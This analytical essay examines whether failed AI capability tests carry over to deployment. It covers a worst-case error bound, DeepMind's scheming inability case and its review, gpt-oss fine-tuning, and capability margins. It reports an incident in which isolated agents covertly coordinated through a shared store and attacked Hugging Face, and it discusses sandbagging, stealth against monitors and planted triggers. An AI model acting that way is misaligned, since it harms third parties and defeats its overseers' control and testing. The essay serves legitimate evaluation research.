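Some differences between testing and deployment are harmless because testers can correct for them. Suppose that a model makes 900 attempts without internet access and succeeds in 9 (1%), and makes 100 with internet access and succeeds in 8 (8%). Its average over the 1,000 attempts is 1.7%. If customers will give it internet access half of the time, the developer can combine the two rates in the new proportions:

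0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%

This is the same as weighting each attempt by its context's share of deployment divided by that context's share of the tests. An attempt with internet access counts 5 times (50% divided by 10%), and one without counts about 0.56 times (50% divided by 90%). The correction reduces precision, because the estimate now depends heavily on the 100 attempts with internet access. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted attempts give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. The correction also assumes that the test attempts within each context resemble the real ones.

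If a context makes up 0% of the tests, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no results to weight. Statisticians therefore require that every context of interest had some chance of entering the sample. Testers can easily meet this requirement for contexts they know about by running some attempts in each, but they cannot do so for contexts nobody has thought of.

OpenAI has gone some way towards sampling real use. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it took past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. An automatic labeller then checked these replies for disallowed content. From the results, OpenAI forecast, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment rule. To test the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with GPT-5.5's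 actual behaviour. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of content.

This is good evidence about ordinary chat, but OpenAI left out conversations that included images or other media, and conversations from users who had not allowed it to use their data, so problems that arise only there could not affect the forecast. Past conversations also show only what people asked of the older model, and people who learn that a new model can do more will ask it for more. The forecast concerns propensity, or what the model tends to write, and attackers trying to bring out a dangerous capability will not behave like a random sample of past users.

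### Srivastava's lower bound

Srivastava, of Johns Hopkins University, worked out how far wrong an estimate of risk can be when dangerous inputs are rarer in tests than in deployment. Call an input a trigger if it sets off harmful behaviour. Let *ε* be the share of triggers among test inputs and *δ* their share among deployment inputs. Compare a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves in exactly the same way except on triggers. A tester draws *m* inputs at random from the test distribution, sees only the model's outputs, and estimates the risk in deployment, which is the average harm per input on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *L* be the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than:

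(*δ* × *L* / 4) × (1 − *ε*)^*m*

The proof starts from the fact that a test can tell the two models apart only if its input is a trigger, so with probability (1 − *ε*)^*m* all the tests give the same results for both. The risks of the two models differ by at least *δ* × *L*. A tester who has seen no trigger can only guess between them, and will be wrong half of the time if the two models are equally likely. Each wrong guess misses the true risk by at least half of the difference, and multiplying these two halves gives the quarter in the formula.

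Suppose that a trigger appears in 1 of 10,000 test inputs and 1 of 10 deployment inputs, and that an unsafe model causes the maximum harm on every trigger and none on other inputs. The true deployment risk is then 0.1 if the model is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. After 1,000 random tests, the lower bound on the tester's expected error is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.02, which is large relative to these risks. Even the best strategy, which reports a risk of about 0.05 whenever no trigger appears, has an expected error of just under 0.05 in the worse case. A tester who reports zero risk after a clean run has an expected error of about 0.09 if the model is unsafe.

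Seeing a trigger with 95% probability takes about 30,000 tests. Drawn from deployment itself, 29 inputs would be enough.

| Share of triggers in the test inputs | Minimum worst-case error after 1,000 tests | After 30,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | almost 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.001 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.024 | about 3 million |
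| None | 0.025 | 0.025 | no number is enough |

The last row describes an unsampled context. When *ε* is zero, (1 − *ε*)^*m* equals 1 for every *m*, so further tests do not reduce the error.

The bound concerns the worst case, and Srivastava states that it does not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. If only 1 model in 100 were unsafe, a tester who always reported zero risk after a clean run would have an average error of about 0.0009. An argument that unsafe models are rare would therefore supply the missing premise. The 1,000 clean tests provide very little support for that argument, because even an unsafe model would pass all of them about 90% of the time.

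Two of the proof's assumptions may also fail in practice. The first is that the tester draws inputs at random. In Srivastava's other example, a self-driving car rarely meets snow in testing and is then sold to someone in a snowy region. A developer that knows about snow can test the car there, so the bound applies only when testers do not know what to look for. The second assumption is that the unsafe model shows no sign of its fault on any other input. A car that skids in snow will probably also handle badly on wet roads. With such warning signs, testers can do better than the bound allows.

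A skilled attacker posing as a tester does not draw inputs at random either, but chooses each one in the light of earlier answers. For testers who work like this, Srivastava proves a much smaller minimum error, (*ε* × *L* / 4) × (1 − *m* × *ε*), which is only about 0.00002 in the worked case. The proof hides the trigger at random, which makes it on average as rare in deployment as in testing, so the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 disappears. (An extension of this result to less clear-cut triggers contains a slip, since its formula gives zero in a case where Srivastava says it matches the original.)

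To show that adaptive testers can also miss a trigger that is common in deployment, Srivastava needs the cryptographic assumption that some functions can be computed by anyone but reversed only with a secret key. In this construction, the deployment environment holds the key and uses it to make every input a trigger. A tester without the key, and with realistic computing power, can do almost no better than guess whether the model is safe. The result also requires that testers cannot compute the function forward, because otherwise they could make triggers themselves. The result fits a model with a deliberately planted secret switch better than it fits a car in snow. The 0.02 and the 30,000 tests in the worked case do not depend on cryptography.

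Srivastava suggests getting around the problem by examining a model's internal workings. But the theorem about this method assumes that the examiner has samples from deployment, which a developer usually lacks before release. In the worked example, about 30 of those samples would probably have revealed the trigger without any internal examination.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tasks in which a model must break into a program through a given flaw. Each agent (a copy of a model working on its own task with tools) ran in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same internal store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the store to exchange more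 than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

These numbers are approximate because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts and expects that some of that model's mistakes went uncaught.

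The incident is compatible with an earlier negative result. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, the day after the agents set up their main message board. According to the card, Sol and the smaller model Terra had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. The internal model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, using an exploit that other agents had already worked out, but failed to get much further. The test conditions still matter, because a model that cannot complete an attack alone may still contribute to one when other agents share their discoveries.

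METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, focused on capabilities rather than alignment, so they provided little evidence about whether agents would leave their assigned tasks and work together on something else.

The incident is better evidence of a different weakness, that testers can be wrong about the context they are sampling. OpenAI believed it was testing isolated agents without internet access. But about 1,200 of the agents were not isolated, and many of those were not offline, so their attempts were not independent. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. For instance, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task in order to learn something useful for the others. METR adds that, without further experiments, it is hard to tell how difficult the milestones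 were, and that the agents did not find a general way to fool the scoring system in the period it studied. Still, a failure rate for agents working alone would not have put an upper bound on what the group could do.

This context had also appeared to some extent in earlier work. OpenAI found that agents in training runs had been leaving notes for one another in the store since May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of the messages at the time. Testing continued on the premise that the agents were isolated, although there was already evidence against it.

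Task difficulty and effort budgets also seem to have mattered. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model had solved despite many attempts, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger effort budgets were more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its products allow. A test with solvable tasks and short runs would probably have produced much less of this behaviour, and might have led testers to think it was rare.

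Critics who conclude from the incident that OpenAI's released products would attack other companies are also extrapolating to a different context. The agents ran without the filters and instructions that come with those products. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The company calls related results preliminary, and METR did not assess the safeguards. Even if the figure is right, a rate 100 times lower would lead to just as many break-ins over 100 times as many uses of the same kind.

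### The reply that all induction goes beyond its sample

A developer may object that requiring a further premise asks too much, because every inductive argument goes beyond its sample. We expect tomorrow's bread to nourish us because past bread did, and engineers judge the bolts they sell by tests that destroyed other bolts of the same type. If a further premise is always necessary and the sample can never prove it, the requirement seems to undermine science and engineering along with AI evaluation.

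As the objection holds, a lack of proof is no reason to reject an extrapolation, but some extrapolations are better than others. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill asked why a single case is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while in other cases a huge number of instances with no known exception counts for very little. A chemist who has carefully measured the melting point of one sample of pure copper can state it for all pure copper. Europeans who had seen thousands of white swans could not safely conclude that all swans are white, and they later found black swans in Australia.

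Whether we can justifiably extend a result to untested cases depends on background knowledge. Copper's melting point depends on its composition, which every pure sample shares, whereas the colour of birds often varies between regions and related species. The engineer's bolts are more like the copper, because the factory makes them from the same steel by the same process and checks that it has done so. To extrapolate well, we need to identify what produced the result in the tested cases and give evidence that it will also be present in the new one. For a model that failed 300 times, we need to know whether the cause would persist in the customer's deployment, as a gap in its knowledge would, or whether the model lacked something the customer might provide, such as a tool.

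When nobody understands the cause, a record of successful predictions can partly substitute for that understanding. OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary chat have a short record of this kind, because the company compared a simulation with real use. That record justifies some trust in the next forecast about ordinary chat, but it doesn't support a forecast about cooperating agents with internet access, for which no such comparison exists.

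A developer might still argue that the result should carry over because nobody has found a relevant difference between the test and deployment contexts. This is also an argument from missing evidence, so it needs its own detection premise, that someone would probably have noticed a difference that mattered. Sometimes that is plausible, for example when the new context is a slightly newer version of the same software and engineers have reviewed the changes. It is much less plausible when the context is new and nobody has looked closely. People at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages weeks before the attack, but the company still ran its tests as though each agent were alone.

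## Arguments that carry a negative result to untested contexts

Developers have offered three reasons to think that a negative result will hold in an untested context. The tests may have given the model more help than any user will. The model may lack a skill that every route to the harm requires. Or it may have fallen so far short of the dangerous level that it will not reach that level before the next test.

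### The harder test

The harder-test argument runs:

- The model failed although the testers gave it a great deal of help, such as expert users, good tools, a large computing budget and further training.
- No deployment context will give it more help than that.
- A model that fails with more help will also fail with less.
- Therefore the model will fail in every deployment context.

Engineers reason this way when they test a new bridge with more weight than traffic will ever put on it. They don't need to know which lorries will cross. Similarly, a developer would not have to foresee every use of its model if it could say that no deployment would give the model more help than the evaluation did.

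OpenAI relied on an argument of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and train it further. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that such a release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the danger by measuring how often their models refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would retrain.

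The OpenAI team therefore trained the model as an attacker would, to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and gave it tools such as a web browser. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

In biology, the strengthened gpt-oss-120b scored one point higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of four tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, ran four more biology tests, and the two models were about level on average. In cybersecurity, the strengthened model never scored above o3, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the High level of its Preparedness Framework. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b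 Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this training.

That conclusion depends on the earlier verdict about o3, which outsiders cannot check. METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of what METR published. METR noted that o3 had outscored the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. A large part of the case for "below High" therefore rested on one test, though OpenAI later added another on which o3 also fell short. When METR asked for clear criteria for High, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss stayed close to or below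 o3's level, but not how far either model was from the threshold.

#### Contexts that no single scale can rank

Contexts differ in many ways, including the user's skill, the tools, the number of tokens, the number of attempts and the presence of other agents, but the argument assumes that they differ along one scale of helpfulness. A test covers a context only if it gives the model at least as much of every kind of help that matters. For example, a test with 50 million tokens and no debugger does not cover a deployment with 10 million tokens and a debugger, because the test lacked the debugger.

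Testing each kind of help separately can miss capabilities that require several kinds at once. A model that needs both a debugger and an expert's advice will fail a test with either one alone, then succeed for a customer who has both. Six kinds of help, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, and six tests that each add one kind leave 57 of them uncovered. One test that includes all six would cover every combination, provided that extra help never makes a model worse.

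The results for gpt-oss show how much the value of a kind of help depends on the task:

| Extra help | Effect in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|
| Web browsing and an end to refusals, in biology | Accounted for most of the improvement |
| Web browsing, in cybersecurity | The model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress 4% of the time |
| Several copies voting on each answer, in biology | No improvement |
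| More attempts at each professional-level cybersecurity challenge | An estimated 367 attempts per challenge would solve 75% of them |

The estimate in the last row also distinguishes two kinds of attacker. Wallace and colleagues thought that hundreds of attempts might be feasible for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws in private, but would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The private group may have less expertise than OpenAI's testers but make more attempts.

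The test also left out some kinds of help. The software around the model was simple, although other researchers had found that agents do better when they can divide a task among subagents. The training examples for cybersecurity included no previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with a smaller budget but better software therefore has more of some resources than the test provided and less of others.

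A developer can reply by showing that a kind of help missing from the evaluation would make little difference. Wallace and colleagues did this for biology training data. OpenAI had removed about half of the biology-related material in certain datasets before training gpt-oss, so an attacker might try to put it back. But o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data included this material, did no better on biology tests. This suggests that restoring the material would not bring quick gains, though the comparison doesn't show what the material might add in combination with better software.

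A developer has a better reply if the model stays on its own servers. The developer can limit the tokens, tools and training that customers get, then run a test that exceeds every limit at once. The second premise then describes how the product works, and the developer can enforce it. The limits also have to cover help from other agents, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

The harder test can therefore support claim 3 for any context that the test matches or exceeds in every kind of help. It can support claim 4 for a hosted model with enforced limits, as long as those limits hold and nobody steals the model. It cannot support claim 5, because someone could always supply more help than the testers did.

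An open-weight release brings claim 4 close to claim 5, because the planned deployment includes whatever anyone does with the model. OpenAI's study supports a narrower claim, that an adversary of the kind it described, using 2025 methods, would probably not bring gpt-oss-120b to High. METR points out that OpenAI had not asked it to consider actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result. The next attacker would then start from the start-up's version, so a limit on what one attacker can spend does not limit how much the model can be improved in total.

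### The missing skill

The missing-skill argument does not need to compare contexts:

- Every route to the harm requires a certain skill.
- The model lacks that skill.
- Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case of this form for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered the model's use inside the company and concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe its two branches in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developers deploy and monitor it, and the ability to use that knowledge. Stealth is the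 ability to act without overseers noticing, and DeepMind set the required level at that of the most skilled humans. The second branch is that Gemini lacked at least one of the two, because it did badly on tests of them.

DeepMind supported the stealth requirement by comparing a model with an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

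The harm requires both skills, so showing that the model lacks either one rules it out. If Gemini is 10% likely to have the necessary stealth and 20% likely to have the necessary awareness, and the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 2%. That chance could be as high as 10% if the skills tend to occur together, which is plausible because a model with both would be unusually good at hiding them from testers.

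#### The external review

Barrett and five colleagues each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method under which a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then modelled the system the case covered, identified ways a model inside the company could cause severe harm, checked each step of the argument, and wrote counter-cases against its most important parts.

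Much of this work was a search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in an argument. A defeater can rebut a claim by giving a reason to think it is false, or undercut it by giving a reason to think the evidence does not support it. Sandbagging is an undercutting defeater, because a model that deliberately fails a stealth test may or may not be capable of stealth. The reviewers list 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted.

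Several of the 20 concern whether failing narrow tasks shows that a model lacks an ability. In nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests instead of 11. A model might know a good deal about its situation and still fail them because it gave up too easily or handled its tools badly. Most tests also ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up through memory or repeated use.

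The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests, on covering tracks and on evading a monitoring program, meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. They concluded that the evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top-human stealth on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They gave no likelihood ratios because they considered the necessary estimates too subjective.

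Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, described the same difficulty after working with a team at Anthropic. He said it would be alarming if a model guessed his password just by looking at him, but that a model's failure to do so would not show it was harmless. His team tried to set separate thresholds for skills such as hacking, planning and social engineering, but could not defend any way of combining them. It then built tests in which the model had to sabotage realistic work while an overseer watched. The team used results from single interactions to simulate a year-long deployment with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and worked backwards from the simulation to a threshold. This avoids having to list the necessary skills, although Duvenaud admitted that the tests were still "toy" and might not measure the hard part of a real attack.

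Better tests would answer some of these doubts about Gemini, but they would not help if severe harm does not require top-human stealth. The reviewers offered two historical cases in which it did not. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case, because access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause the harm.

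Knight Capital is a weak counterexample by the reviewers' own standard. Because DeepMind had not defined severe harm, the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident, and Knight lost less than $500 million. The CrowdStrike outage does meet the standard, but it was an accident. A model that wanted to cause such an outage would need some skill to know which change would do it and some stealth to make that change look innocent. The case is therefore strong evidence against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but weaker evidence that a scheming model needs no stealth.

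The reviewers also mention Société Générale, which I think is the closer parallel to scheming. A junior trader there hid his positions behind fictitious trades, and the French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008. He needed some stealth, but he probably wasn't among the world's most skilled deceivers.

Although DeepMind's case was about scheming, its headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, which also covers accidents. The reviewers asked DeepMind about the claim before they began, and understood that it was deliberately broad because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm of any kind. They described ways a model could cause such harm without either skill. In one, a researcher tests an agent in a sandbox with a privileged account and open internet access. In another, an engineer's coding assistant changes the settings of a live system,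 a colleague approves the change, and the system fails under load. The reviewers rated these scenarios moderately plausible without additional safeguards.

A deployment can also make up for a skill the model lacks. The prompt may state facts about the model's circumstances that the model would otherwise have to infer, and a long series of innocent-looking steps may need less stealth than a single suspicious one. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not need exceptional stealth, because staff who saw their messages did not recognise that the messages were important.

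If there is a 30% chance that the model could cause severe harm by a route that doesn't require the two skills, the overall chance that it could cause such harm is at least 30%, however good the tests are. Cutting the chance that the model has both skills from 2% to zero would hardly change the total, so a developer with limited time would do better to study the possible routes than to add a twelfth test of awareness.

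#### Possible replies

DeepMind had the chance to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply. It could fairly object that the reviewers judged the case as if it had to justify a deployment decision, though they acknowledged that it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They also credited DeepMind with setting out the argument and its weaknesses more openly than most developers do.

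DeepMind could reply more substantially by narrowing its claim. It could restrict the claim to scheming, describe the oversight in detail, lower the level of stealth it considers dangerous, and test the model with the tools and memory employees would use with it. The reviewers recommend most of these changes. They also recommend requiring the model to lack both skills instead of either, so that a mistake about one would not invalidate the whole case. The narrower argument would be more reliable but harder for a model to satisfy.

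The argument is stronger where the definition of the harm includes the skill. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns models that could substitute for scarce experts. If a model makes mistakes that only such an expert would catch, it cannot substitute for one, and a user able to correct it would not have needed the substitute. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 works as a missing-skill argument of this kind. The argument can still fail if another AI system or a person with moderate training can correct the mistakes.

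A missing-skill argument can in principle support claim 5, because a skill that every route requires is missing in every context. This would require showing that no realistic user, tool, partner or further training could supply the skill, which DeepMind did not claim to show. DeepMind argued for claim 4 for internal deployment, but did not say whether "internal" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, so it is unclear which contexts the claim covers. The published evidence seems to me to support claim 3 for internal uses that closely resemble the tests, and to support claim 4 only weakly.

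### The margin

The harder test and the missing skill both concern a model as it is on the day of the test. Tools improve, users learn, and the developer trains successors. The margin argument tries to show that a negative result will remain true for a while:

- The model fell short of the dangerous level by a known margin.
- Foreseeable improvements before the next test will be smaller than that margin.
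- The next test will take place on time and would reveal that the margin had gone.
- Therefore the model, or its immediate successors, will stay below the dangerous level until then.

Google DeepMind uses this reasoning in its safety policy. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could become dangerous in a given field, and sets a lower alert threshold for each. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, if a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the critical level. DeepMind's safety case on scheming likewise extended its conclusion to "immediate successors" within four months.

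How far below the critical level the alert threshold has to be depends on the speed of progress and the time between tests. If the relevant ability doubles every *D* months and the next test is *t* months away, it will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in the meantime:

| Months until the next test | Growth if ability doubles every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
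| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |

If ability doubles every four months, a developer that tests every four months has to set the alert threshold at half the critical level or lower, and one that tests once a year has to set it at an eighth or lower.

The same formula gives the time until a negative finding expires. If a model's measured capability is *A* and the critical level is *C*, the finding expires after *D* × log₂(*C*/*A*) months. For example, if a model can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours, and the danger begins at 40 hours, the gap is two doublings. At one doubling every four months, the finding expires after eight months. If the tests understated the model's ability by a factor of two, only one doubling remains and the finding expires after four months.

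An evaluation could realistically understate capability by that much. In AISI's cybersecurity estimates, a larger token budget raised the length of tasks the best current models could handle from about 2 hours to about 14. If 14 hours were the critical level, a developer who tested with the smaller budget would calculate a margin of 2.8 doublings and expect it to last about 11 months. But any customer willing to pay for the larger budget could reach the critical level on the day of release.

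#### The record in 2026

These periods can be short. In July 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level. Twenty-nine days later, it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and 56 days after the July finding it confirmed that Astra had. A four-month extension of the July finding to successor models would have been false for about the last two months. AISI's negative result for Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower lasted only from April to May.

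Neither case refutes the margin argument, because no one stated a margin in either. Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones, so a sensible alert threshold would have been crossed in April. OpenAI did not publish how far Sol was from Critical. In biology, Anthropic's finding that its models were below CB-2 held for three releases between September and November. But the models' measured help to participants rose sharply between the last two releases, and without a stated cut-off, nobody outside the company can work out when that finding will stop holding.

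METR's criticism of the gpt-oss thresholds also applies here, because outsiders can't measure the margin between a score and a threshold if the threshold is secret. METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them fixed across releases. Where new tests make that difficult, it suggests sharing updated thresholds with the public or with reviewers before running the evaluation.

#### Progress that is not smooth

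The calculation assumes steady growth, but progress on a particular danger may not be steady. A model that has learned 15 of the 16 steps of an exploit may learn the last one in a single update, which would increase what an attacker can do much more than it would increase the score.

Developers are also trying to give models the abilities that evaluations found missing. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness, planning and an understanding of other minds make a model more useful, so DeepMind was working to build the abilities whose absence its safety case relied on. This makes it harder to assume that a negative result will hold for a fixed period.

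Tests for stealth have a further problem, because a model that becomes stealthy enough will pass them undetected. The third premise then fails just when the developer needs it. Barrett and colleagues say that evaluations are therefore valid only for a limited time, and that DeepMind gave no reason to think this one was still valid.

The best answer is to replace a fixed date with a list of events that end the claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest retesting after a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. They also suggest stating the model versions, contexts and capability levels beyond which the case no longer holds. OpenAI's assessment of Astra fits this approach because a new model prompted it. But staff were already using Astra when the company began to doubt that the model was below Critical. If a danger can arise inside the company, retesting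 at release is too late, so the first internal use has to trigger the retest.

With such triggers, the margin argument can extend claim 3 or claim 4 to a stated date, for named versions of a model and under limits the developer enforces. It is strongest for a single version on the developer's own servers, because only the tools and users around it can change. It is weaker for successors, whose abilities the developer must forecast. It can't support claim 5, which has no end date.

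For open-weight models, the margin argument has to cover an indefinite period, because people will keep using their copies with tools that do not exist yet. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models may reach High capability.

Wallace and colleagues also see a danger in comparing each new model only with those already available. Part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that other open-weight models scored at or near its level on most biology tests, so the release added little. If every developer reasons this way, and each release is 10% more capable than the best one before it, eight releases will more than double the capability available to everyone, although no single release made much difference. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to judge the absolute level of danger too. A developer that finds its hosted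 model too dangerous can restrict it the same day, but OpenAI would have no way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b if it discovered the same.

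## The sceptical argument and the replies that keep one standard for knowing

A harder test, a missing skill or a known margin can give a developer good evidence for claim 4, that the model would fail in every context of the planned deployment. But none of them rules out every way the claim could be false. For example, the model may have failed its tests on purpose. A critic may conclude from such a possibility that the developer does not know that claim 4 is true, however good the evidence is.

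This is the sceptical kind of argument from ignorance, and its conclusion concerns only what the developer knows. Claim 4 could be true, or even very probable, without the developer knowing it. A critic who concluded that claim 4 is false because nobody knows it to be true would commit the fallacy of the same name.

### The argument and the principle behind it

Leite (2009), in *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, credits the name "Argument from Ignorance" to the philosopher Keith DeRose, who used it in a 1995 paper. The argument starts from a sceptical hypothesis, a possibility in which someone would be wrong about ordinary things without being able to tell. The usual example is that the person is a bodiless brain in a vat, receiving signals that produce exactly the experiences of someone with a body:

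- I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat.
- If I do not know that, I do not know that I have hands.
- Therefore I do not know that I have hands.

The first premise seems true because no ordinary check would help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007) points out, a brain in a vat could also have the experience of waving its arms. Applied to an evaluation, the argument runs:

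- The developer does not know that the model is not holding back in tests and going to show the capability in deployment.
- If the developer does not know that, it does not know that deployment will be free of the capability.
- Therefore the developer does not know that deployment will be free of the capability.

The possibility in the first premise is the holding-back hypothesis. The second premise relies on closure, the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, is in a position to know the other. Vogel's *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* gives the example that anyone who knows that a friend is wearing a yellow tie knows that the friend is wearing a tie. Claim 4 entails that the holding-back hypothesis is false, because a model that will fail throughout deployment will not show the capability there. By closure, if the developer is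 not in a position to know that the hypothesis is false, it does not know claim 4.

Closure does not support the first premise. Fred Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970) points out that G. E. Moore also relied on closure when he answered sceptics by insisting that he knew ordinary things. The sceptic starts from the claim that we don't know the hypothesis is false and infers that we don't know the ordinary fact, while Moore started from the claim that we know the ordinary fact and inferred that we know the hypothesis is false.

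### Choosing the hypothesis

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* quotes DeRose on how a sceptic picks a hypothesis. The hypothesis must be one we would still believe false even if it were true, and we must be in at least as strong a position to know that it is false as we are to know the ordinary fact.

The holding-back hypothesis meets both conditions. If the model were holding back, testers would see the same failures and would probably believe that it was trying. The hypothesis can be true only if claim 4 is false, so a critic who grants that claim 4 is 95% probable must also grant that the hypothesis is at most 5% probable.

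A vaguer hypothesis, such as "Some deployment context will bring out the capability", would not work because it merely denies claim 4. The first premise would then be that the developer does not know that every deployment context will be free of the capability. This restates the conclusion, so the argument would give no reason to accept that conclusion.

The hypothesis that some context would bring out the capability contradicts claim 5 but is consistent with claim 4. A thief might bring out the capability by retraining a stolen copy, even if no customer ever does. The developer can therefore know claim 4 without knowing that this hypothesis is false, so the second premise fails. A critic who says that a model "could" do something dangerous still has to show that the possibility is relevant to the planned deployment.

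Claim 4 could be true even if the model is holding back in tests, because the model might go on holding back after release. Barry Stroud's version of the argument, which Leite describes, covers this case. On Stroud's principle, a person who knows something must also know that anything they recognise as incompatible with their *knowing* it is false. If the model faked its failures, those failures could not give the developer knowledge of claim 4, even if the claim were true. To know claim 4, the developer would therefore have to know that the failures were genuine.

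### Radical, lottery-like and ordinary doubts

A radical doubt, such as the possibility of being a brain in a vat, would undermine most of what people think they know. The equivalent in an evaluation would be the possibility that an all-powerful deceiver wrote every log. That possibility would cast as much doubt on claim 1 as on claim 4, and as much on tests of bridges and medicines as on tests of AI models.

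Vogel's parked car example raises a different kind of doubt. Someone parks a car on Avenue A in a large city and, a few hours later, clearly remembers where it is. Most people would say that the owner knows where the car is. Many would also say that the owner does not know that the car hasn't been stolen and driven away, even though this follows from its still being on Avenue A. If both answers are right, closure fails.

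Vogel compares parking in such a city to entering a lottery in which the prize is having the car stolen. The comparison rests on three features:

- A theft would not be abnormal.
- Crime statistics give the owner some reason, though a small one, to expect it.
- The owner has no better reason for confidence than the owners of similar cars, some of whom will lose theirs.

The brain in a vat has none of these features, because we know of no such brains and have no statistics about them.

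Suppose a release will bring 10,000 combinations of users and tools that testers did not sample, and that in earlier models about one such combination in 10,000 revealed a capability that tests had missed. The developer can be 99.99% confident that any one combination will not do this, but has the same reason for confidence about each of the others. In that case, claim 3, which is about a single context, is like the belief that one particular parked car is still in its place.

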